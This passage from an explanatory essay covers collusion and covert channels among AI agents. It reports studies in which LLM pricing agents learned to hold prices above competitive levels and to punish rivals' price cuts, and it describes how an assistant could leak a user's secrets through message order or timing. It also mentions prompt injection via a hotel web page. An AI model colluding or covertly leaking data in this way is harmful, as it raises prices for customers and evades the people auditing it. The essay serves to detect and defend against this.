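| 700 MHz, 2008 | One for most licences | Hidden | 99.97% | 0.03% | 0.77% |

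After the first auction, bidders with nine amounts to choose from almost always chose the lowest. But the first auction also had many small bidders and no minimum opening bids, either of which might explain part of the change. The last row is weaker evidence because most licences in 2008 had only one permitted amount, so the rules alone kept nearly every bid at the minimum.

Hiding bidders' names seems to have reduced retaliation. By their strictest definition of retaliation, Bajari and Yeo found 38 episodes in 2006 and 17 in 2008. The 2008 auction had more than twice as many bids, so the rate fell further, from 2.3 to 0.5 per thousand bids. By their loosest definition, the rate fell from about 20 to 8. Some of the 2008 episodes are probably coincidences, since a company could not be sure whom it was punishing, and the same search presumably picked up coincidences in 2006 too. Bajari and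 Yeo regard their results as suggestive, not as proof of collusion in any of the auctions.

### Fares that nobody could buy

Airlines had an even richer protocol. The Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP), which the large US airlines owned, collected fares from almost every domestic airline and sent them to the other airlines and to the reservation systems travel agents used. An airline could attach a footnote code to each fare, along with first and last ticket dates, which set when sales would begin and end.

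In December 1992 the Department of Justice sued ATP and eight airlines. Its *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994) describes how it believed they had used these fields. An airline that wanted to charge more would file a higher fare with a first ticket date in the future. The others would file the same fare and date if they agreed, or a different fare if they did not. The airlines kept postponing the date until all of them had matched the fare. Nobody could buy the proposed fare in the meantime, so the airlines could negotiate without losing sales.

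Airlines used footnote codes to link fares on different routes. In April 1989 American Airlines offered a discount on a few flights between Dallas and Chicago, and Delta extended it to all of its flights on that route. American then filed the same discount between Dallas and Atlanta, two of Delta's hubs, with the same footnote code and expiry date as its Chicago fares. Delta cut its discount back to two flights, and American withdrew the Atlanta fares before they expired. The price of a round trip between Dallas and Chicago rose by as much as $138 for many travellers.

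The government counted more than fifty such agreements. Its economist estimated that one of them cost passengers at least $11 million in 29 of the 400 markets it affected. The airlines settled without admitting anything, so no court tested these claims at trial.

Ticket dates have a more plausible legitimate use than the last digits of a bid, because passengers might want to know when a fare will end. The Department checked the dates and found that they were wrong 54 per cent of the time. A defender can run the same check on agents. If a protocol has a field for how long an offer will last, and offers regularly end on a different day, the field probably does not serve customers.

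The settlement imposed these terms for ten years:

- Airlines could publish only fares that were already on sale.
- They could give a last ticket date only for a sale they had advertised to the public, or to match another airline's sale.
- They could not use duplicate or empty footnotes, or put unrelated information in fare codes.
- They could not file a fare solely to tell other airlines about their plans.
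- ATP could not send fare changes to airlines earlier or more often than the reservation systems received them.

The first of these terms does the most to make signaling risky. If every fare has to be on sale, an airline that proposes an increase can lose customers until the others follow. A marketplace for agents could impose the same rule by treating every price an agent sends as an offer that a customer can accept.

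An airline can use even a real fare as a signal if it withdraws the fare fast enough. Air Freight News reported that government lawyers at the trial over JetBlue's plan to buy Spirit Airlines claimed airlines were still alerting each other by posting fare changes and quickly cancelling them.

### High prices without a signal

The settlement left each airline free to set its fares in response to its competitors' public fares. Such responses can keep prices high by themselves. In tacit collusion, sellers reach high prices only by reacting to each other's ordinary moves. Nobody needs a code, a proposal or an agreement. (Cramton and Schwartz use the term more widely and count coded bids as tacit collusion too.)

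A simple market shows how it works. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make. In each period they set prices p₁ and p₂, and the first seller's sales are

q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1).

The 1 at the end represents customers who buy nothing. A seller that cuts its price takes customers from its rival and attracts some who would not otherwise have bought.

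| Situation | First seller's price | Second seller's price | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each sets its best price against the other's | 1.473 | 1.473 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge what a monopolist would | 1.925 | 1.925 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| The first seller undercuts the monopoly price | 1.662 | 1.925 | 41.2 | 20.1 |

The first row is the competitive benchmark, a Nash equilibrium in which neither seller could earn more in a single period by changing only its own price. At the monopoly price, a seller can earn about 7 more for one period by undercutting the other. But if the other seller responds by dropping to the competitive price, both then earn about 11 less in every period until prices recover. A seller that expects this response will keep its price high.

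Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) used this market to test Q-learning, an older method in which a program learns by trial and error how much profit each price eventually brings. Their programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. They also learned to punish a price cut by lowering their own prices, then gradually raising them again over several periods. Critics doubted that companies would use such programs, because the programs needed long and costly training and competitors could easily exploit them.

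### Language models that set prices

Language models can set prices without special training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two of them in the same kind of market. Each agent saw the prices both had charged over the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Neither agent knew the formula for sales or that its competitor was a program. The researchers instructed both agents to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion, retaliation or price wars.

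The main experiment used GPT-4, with 21 runs of 300 periods for each of two sets of instructions that differed by a few lines. One version repeated the instruction to protect long-run profit, and the other included a statement that a lower price could increase sales. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both versions, but they were higher with the first, and total profits there came close to a monopolist's.

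To find out why, Fish and colleagues rewound some runs and replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so worries of this kind help keep prices up. Agents also tended to raise or lower their prices after their competitor did, and this tendency was stronger with the first version. That pattern fits reward and punishment, but an agent that merely copied its competitor would produce a similar one.

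The August 2026 version of the paper reports that the main results also held with GPT-5.2, with two different pricing programs, and in auctions where the winner pays its own bid. In a separate study, *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents acting as sellers chose how much of several goods to supply. They divided the market between them, much as the spectrum bidders had tried to do with licences.

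Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the main experiment with a different model, DeepSeek-V3.1, using the same instructions and number of runs, and found a weaker effect. With the instructions that had previously produced the highest prices, 76 per cent of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5 per cent went above the monopoly price. With the other instructions, 29 per cent of runs ended above the competitive price, and the average price was below that level.

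The wording of the instructions matters in both studies, but high prices are not inevitable. Both studies used a market with very few sellers, where each can see exactly what the others charge. Real sellers often have more competitors and are less certain about who caused a fall in sales.

### Why a tighter protocol does not help

The agents in these experiments had about the most restricted protocol possible, since each sent only one number per period. A gateway that put that number in a standard form and released it at a fixed time would not change the results.

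A leakage bound does not help either, because agents can collude using only public prices.

Limiting agents to fewer prices would not make collusion easier to prevent. Even with only a high price and a low one, an agent could charge the high price as long as its competitor did, and punish a low price by charging the low price itself. This takes 1 bit per period, which is consistent with Schroeder de Witt's argument that capable agents need very little capacity to coordinate. A short price list might even help them collude, since there are fewer high prices to settle on.

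Removing the last digits of a bid worked because the auction did not need them, but a market needs prices that change with costs and demand. The remaining remedies therefore change what sellers can see, how soon they can react, or how much they gain from a high price, and each also burdens honest participants.

### Hiding competitors' moves

An agent cannot punish a price cut that it cannot see. A marketplace could therefore have hotels send their offers to each guest's assistant without revealing them to other hotels.

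Hiding this information is harder for room rates than for auction bids, because a hotel's agent could pose as a guest and ask competitors for their prices. It can also hurt honest sellers. When the FCC planned to hide names in 2008, MetroPCS and others objected that small companies relied on other bidders' identities to reassure their lenders. Cramton and Schwartz's slides had recommended anonymous auctions where competition was weak, but Cramton argued in a letter for AT&T that anonymity would make the 2008 auction less efficient. A phone company may have a legitimate reason to care which competitor is winning the licences next to its own.

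### Sealed bids

In a sealed auction, everyone bids once without seeing the other bids, so nobody can react to them until the auction is over. Cramton and Schwartz describe an example with two identical items and two bidders who each want both. The two highest bids win, and winners pay the third-highest bid for each item.

If the bids are sealed, there are two stable outcomes. Either each bidder bids its true value for both items, or each bids for only one. In the second case the third-highest bid is zero, so the seller earns nothing. If the price rises in public while the bidders watch each other, only the second outcome is stable under the example's assumptions. Each bidder sees that the auction will end at once if it stops bidding for a second item, and it gains more from one item at a low price than from two at a high price.

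Sealing the bids therefore makes a competitive result possible but does not guarantee it. It offers less protection if the same agents meet in repeated auctions and learn each result, because they can use the next auction to punish an agent that broke from the collusion.

The FCC had good reasons for choosing an open auction. The technology was new, and bidders could use each other's bids to judge what a licence was worth. They could also switch to a different set of licences as prices rose. With sealed bids, a company might win half of a network that is useless without the other half.

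### Slower reactions

The longer competitors take to notice a price cut, the longer the seller who makes it profits. In the two-seller market, a cut that the other seller notices after one period earns about 7 extra, and a single period of competitive prices would cost the seller more than that. If the other seller notices only after ten periods, the cut earns about 74 extra, and prices would then have to stay low for at least seven periods to make it unprofitable.

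A marketplace could get this effect by publishing past prices late, or by letting sellers change their prices only once a day. A daily limit also stops sellers from posting a price and cancelling it minutes later. But a hotel that receives a large cancellation at noon could not cut its rates until the next day, so it might be left with empty rooms that guests would have booked at a lower price. Sellers who are patient enough can still sustain high prices at the slower pace.

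### Rules on outcomes

A regulator can act on prices without changing the protocol. Garra tested three measures with the DeepSeek agents. One, a warning in the agents' instructions, lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Another, deducting expected damages from the agents' profits, lowered them further, to near that level.

The effect of a penalty on a cartel's price depends on the form of the penalty. Garra took this idea from a 2005 model by the economist Joseph Harrington. In the model, a fixed fine does not change the price a cartel eventually settles on, but damages that grow with the overcharge lower it, because each further price increase adds to the damages.

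The overcharge is difficult to measure. In an experiment, the researcher wrote the formula for sales and can calculate the competitive price exactly, but nobody has that formula for hotel rooms. Rates may be high because of a festival or a rise in wages. A regulator who guesses the competitive price too low will punish hotels that have done nothing wrong, and one who guesses too high will let hotels collude up to that price without being punished.

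Adding another seller had the strongest effect in Garra's tests. The newcomer set its prices at random, and the other two agents ended up charging less than the competitive benchmark for that market. The spectrum auction also suggests that more competition weakens collusion. The signallers' discount was about half as large on the licences reserved for smaller bidders, where more companies competed. But a real seller can't price at random for long without losing money, so someone would have to cover its losses. A marketplace can more easily attract real competitors, for example by letting an assistant request offers from every hotel in a city at once. This would do little for a guest who has to stay near a particular hospital with only two hotels beside it.

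## Testing the result

Defences such as sorted lists and fixed sending windows can fail when running in real software, so a defender has to test the finished system. Developers of secure operating systems had to do the same.

### What developers had to document

The 1985 criteria required developers of systems in class B2 and above to report tests of how well their defences slowed covert channels. According to the National Computer Security Center, developers could estimate a channel's original rate by engineering judgement, but had to measure the rate on the running system after adding a defence. The same tests could confirm that a potential channel was real.

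Developers had to document the storage channels they found, and the Center wanted them to use a search method that independent evaluators could repeat with the same results. Rate measurements also had to be repeatable, so developers recorded component speeds, memory and cache sizes, and the system's starting state. They also reported how much the results changed with the configuration, because officials approving a site might be using a different one.

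The criteria required auditing for storage channels but not for timing channels. Developers had to identify the events that could show a storage channel was in use, and state the rate of any known storage channel the audit system could not detect.

For an agent, the equivalent record would include the model's version and settings, its instructions, the tools it can call and the date of the test. The date matters because a provider can update a hosted model without changing the protocol.

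### What an audit log misses

Audit records in 1993 typically listed the program, the object it used, their security levels, the type of event and whether it succeeded. They had no field for the variable that carried a signal. An error such as "table full" might show that a program had checked the table, but a success could mean that the program was sending a signal, reading one or doing ordinary work. Several channels could also share one operation. The National Computer Security Center therefore advised developers to add the variable to the record, along with enough detail to tell the sender from the receiver.

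Some timing channels are impractical to log. In a channel through a shared memory bus, like the one in the VAX kernel, the signal consists of ordinary memory accesses, so a complete log would need an entry for every access. Similarly, when agents share a hosted model, the user's gateway can log that a reply was slow, but not which other customer's work delayed it.

A gateway's log of its own messages can also omit information that an auditor needs. If the log records times to the nearest second and the hotel measures them to the millisecond, the hotel can detect timing differences that the auditor cannot. If the log records only the requests sent, it has no entry for a window that the assistant skipped. An auditor also cannot check whether the order of the amenities varied with the diagnosis unless the log contains the diagnosis, which makes the log as sensitive as the data it is meant to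 protect.

### Changing only the secret

A paired-run test does not depend on finding suspicious entries in a log. The tester runs the assistant twice, changes only the secret, and compares everything the receiver can observe. For the travel assistant, the test could work as follows:

1. The tester writes two profiles of a fictional user that differ only in the reason for the trip, such as medical treatment in one and a conference in the other.
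2. Both runs start with the same model, instructions and empty memory. A script plays the hotel's agent, so that the same request always gets the same reply.
3. The tester records what reaches the hotel: the exact text of each request, its arrival time, the number of retries and errors, and when the exchange ends. The matrix of potential channels shows what to include.
4. The tester compares the two records.

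The test also works for information that the assistant may partly disclose. Suppose the protocol has price bands $250 wide, and two users would pay at most $260 and $480. Both belong in the band from $251 to $500, so their requests should be the same. If the requests differ, the assistant is revealing more than the band.

Real medical records may be longer than other records, so the assistant may take longer to read them. It is worth testing with both equal and realistic profile lengths, because equal lengths hide this leak, while realistic lengths can make it unclear whether the length or the diagnosis caused a difference.

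### Why one run is not enough

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2010) explains why inspecting a single run can't establish noninterference. It treats a run as a sequence of states and a system as the set of all its possible runs. An inspector can check some security rules one run at a time, such as a rule that forbids a program from writing to the network after reading a file.

Noninterference requires that secrets make no difference to what an observer sees, so testing it means comparing runs with different secrets. A request that lists the lift first may be harmless if the assistant would have sent the same request for a guest attending a conference, but the inspector cannot learn that from the request alone.

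Formally, a rule about single runs is a set P of permitted runs, and a system T satisfies it if T ⊆ P. A hyperproperty is a set H of permitted systems, and T satisfies it if T ∈ H. One strict form of noninterference requires that if two runs look the same to the observer at the start, they continue to look the same. One pair of runs can show that a system breaks this rule, but showing that the system obeys it requires covering every pair.

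Clarkson and Schneider proved that an analyst can verify rules of this kind by treating two copies of the system as one larger system and proving an ordinary single-run property of it. A paired-run test makes the same comparison, but for only one pair of runs at a time. Standard logics for specifying program behavior refer to one run at a time, so *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) proposed two logics that can refer to several at once.

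A specification can satisfy a security rule that its implementation breaks. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. But a program that always outputs the secret bit fits this description and leaks the secret. Likewise, an assistant can comply with a protocol that allows any order and still leak information through the order of the amenities. The defender therefore has to test the assistant as well as review the protocol, and test it again when the model changes.

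### Comparing distributions

Because a language model's output is partly random, two runs may differ even if the secret has no effect. If the assistant put the five amenities in a completely random order, the order would differ in 119 of every 120 pairs on average. The tester therefore has to compare how often each message occurs. Probabilistic noninterference requires

P(m | s₁) = P(m | s₂)

for every observation m and every pair of secrets s₁ and s₂. It is not enough for the same messages to be possible under both secrets. If the assistant listed the lift first for 60 per cent of patients and 20 per cent of other guests, the hotel would learn something from the order even though any guest's request might start with the lift.

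*A Statistical Test for Information Leaks Using Continuous Mutual Information* (Chothia and Guha, 2011) describes a way to look for such differences. The tester picks a secret at random for each run, records what an observer sees, and estimates the mutual information between the secret and the observations. The estimate tends to be above zero even when nothing leaks, because chance produces small differences between any two samples.

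To allow for this, the tester replaces the secret in each record with a randomly chosen one, which breaks any real connection, and estimates the mutual information again. The tester repeats this at least 100 times, and preferably a few thousand, to see what estimates to expect from a system with no leak. If the original estimate is higher than 95 per cent of these new estimates, the tester concludes that the data show a leak.

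Chothia and Guha used the test on electronic passports. A passport took longer to reject a recorded message if the message came from one of its own earlier sessions, so someone could use the delay to recognise the passport. In samples from four countries' passports, the response time revealed between 0.95 and 1 bit about whether the passport was the one from the recorded session. They then simulated a simple defence by adding a fixed delay to the faster replies. The estimates fell to between 0.02 and 0.09 bits, but the test still found a leak in three of the four passports. Four standard statistical tests missed the leak in the German one.

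Chothia and Guha also rewrote an open-source version of the passport's software so that it did the same decryption work in both cases. In 500 samples, the test found no evidence of a leak. They caution that such a result does not prove there is no leak, and that more sensitive equipment might detect one.

The test assumes that runs with the same secret are independent and follow the same probabilities. This assumption fails if the assistant remembers earlier runs or if the provider's servers are busier in the afternoon. The varying load is one reason to choose the secret at random for each run rather than do all the runs with one secret in the morning.

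Sampling error grows with the number of possible messages. With 1,000 runs, two equally likely diagnoses and 120 equally likely orders, an assistant that leaks nothing would appear to leak about 0.09 bits on average. Chothia and Guha found that, for discrete observations such as these orders, accurate results generally take more runs than the number of possible secrets multiplied by the number of possible observations. That means more than 240 runs for the order alone and more than 122,880 for all 61,440 versions of the original request. Testing each part of the message separately takes far fewer runs, but it can miss a leak that appears only when the hotel considers two parts together.

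The free tool leakiEst automates this kind of analysis. According to the *User Manual for leakiEst v.1.4* by Chothia, Kawamoto and Novakovic, it estimates mutual information and an adversary's advantage in a single guess, and tests whether a very small leak differs from zero.

### Testing the order of the amenities

Suppose a tester runs the original travel assistant, before the runtime sorts its lists, 500 times with a medical trip and 500 times with a conference. The assistant lists the lift first in 130 of the medical runs (26 per cent) and 100 of the conference runs (20 per cent).

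The estimated leakage is 0.0037 bits. If the diagnosis had no effect, samples of this size would give an average estimate of about 0.0007 bits, and 95 per cent of estimates would be below about 0.0028. The result is above that threshold, so it counts as evidence of a leak.

This result could still be a false alarm. A tester who checks seven independent attributes at this threshold has about a 30 per cent chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing leaks, so the next step is to repeat the test for the order with new runs. The same test could miss a smaller leak. If the true rates were 23 and 20 per cent, a test with 1,000 runs would miss the difference about four times in five.

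The leak in this example would be of little use to the hotel by itself. If one guest in ten is a patient, seeing the lift listed first raises the probability that the guest is a patient from 10 to about 12.6 per cent. In the earlier surcharge example, charging extra made sense only above about 29 per cent. Sorting the list is still worth doing, because it removes the leak and takes almost no effort.

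### A thousand pairs without a difference

Now suppose the runtime sorts the amenities and sends one message per window, and the user has specified the exact room, price band and arrival time. The two requests in each pair should then be identical. The tester runs 1,000 independent pairs and finds no difference within any pair.

If a proportion p of all such pairs differed, the chance of seeing no difference in 1,000 would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.003, so the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate of differences is about 0.3 per cent. For other large samples with no differences, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of pairs. Even at 0.3 per cent, a million similar bookings could include about 3,000 with differences.

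The pairs must be independent. If the tester used only 20 fictional users and ran each of them 50 times, the tester would learn little about other users. In the extreme case, where each user's pairs either all differ or all match, the upper limit on the proportion of users affected would be about 14 per cent.

The 0.3 per cent limit also applies only to the tested assistant under the tested conditions. It does not cover a deliberate sender, which might signal only to one particular hotel or only when it holds a more valuable secret. It also does not cover a prompt injection that someone adds to a hotel's web page after the test. Running more pairs of the same kind would lower the limit but would still not cover these cases.

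A capacity bound does cover them, because it holds even if the assistant behaves perfectly in every test and badly afterwards.

The bound depends on the runtime working as designed, and the defender can test that. A test program takes the model's place and submits every permitted request in many forms, with lists in different orders, numbers written in different ways and replies sent at different times. It also submits invalid requests. The tester then counts the distinguishable messages that reach the hotel in each window. If there are more than 65 (the 64 permitted requests and a dummy), the runtime isn't working as designed and the calculated bound is wrong.

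This is close to what the 1993 guide required, because it measures the channel after the defence is in place and does not rely on the sender's good behaviour. But like the VAX team's measurements of fuzzy time, it cannot prove that no extra capacity remains, because the tester may not have thought of every input.

### What a proof covers

A proof can cover every run, including those no tester would think to try, but only for the system and property it describes. The seL4 proof, for example, covers the kernel's code but not timing. Tests on real hardware can find leaks outside a proof's scope.

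Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, offers proofs about a design for groups of agents. A human expert first writes an ontology, a structured description of the things, processes and rules in a field such as medical billing. A language model uses this ontology to decide which agents are needed and which part of the shared data each should see. The agents can only propose changes. An ordinary program, which Sterling calls the meta-agent, accepts or rejects each proposal by checking it against fixed rules, then records the decision in a log that can be added to but not changed.

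One of the results, the confinement proposition, concerns what can affect an agent's output. Let s₁ and s₂ be two states of the shared data, and let view(s) be the part that a given agent sees. Let ω be the record of everything that comes from outside, including the language model's replies and the order in which agents act. The proposition states that

if view(s₁) = view(s₂), then output(view(s₁), ω) = output(view(s₂), ω).

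So data that an agent cannot see does not affect what it proposes, as long as the outside responses are the same. One of Sterling's examples is an agent that tracks the repair of a single software vulnerability. It cannot reveal details of another organisation's vulnerability because it never receives them.

The proof takes only a few lines because Sterling defines an agent as a function of its view and ω. It applies to running software only if the software fits that definition. The software would not fit if a tool read data outside the agent's view, or if the language model retained information from an earlier conversation about that data. Sterling acknowledges that real software has bugs and recommends adding a monitoring layer to detect the behaviour the design is supposed to prevent.

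The proposition does not limit what an agent's output reveals about the data it does see. An agent that copied its entire view into every proposal would satisfy it. If the travel assistant's view included the diagnosis, it could list the lift first for patients without violating the proposition. The proposition therefore supports withholding data, but it does not bound the leakage of data that the agent needs.

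The meta-agent's rules do not fill this gap. Sterling proves that every state the system reaches satisfies them, which is useful for a rule such as a spending limit. But each rule applies to one state at a time, and checking noninterference requires comparing runs. The log might create another channel, because it records rejected proposals as well as accepted ones, and Sterling's proofs do not cover who can read it.

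### Evidence to ask for

Someone reviewing an agent protocol should ask for:

- **Channels:** a list of what the sender can vary and who can observe it, with the code and documents behind the list, so that another analyst can repeat the search.
- **Capacity:** an upper bound for each receiver over a whole task, including retries, and the parts of the runtime on which it depends.
- **Defences:** measurements with the defences switched on and a test program in place of the model.
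- **Paired runs:** the secrets changed, the number of different users, everything compared, and the precision of the timing.
- **Statistics:** the estimated leakage, the range expected with no leak, and the smallest leak that the test would probably have detected.
- **Proofs:** the exact property proved, the software it covers, and anything left out, such as timing.
- **Logs:** what they record, who can read them, and the capacity of each channel they cannot capture.
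- **Changes:** the model version and test date, and which updates to the model, tools or schema will trigger a new test.
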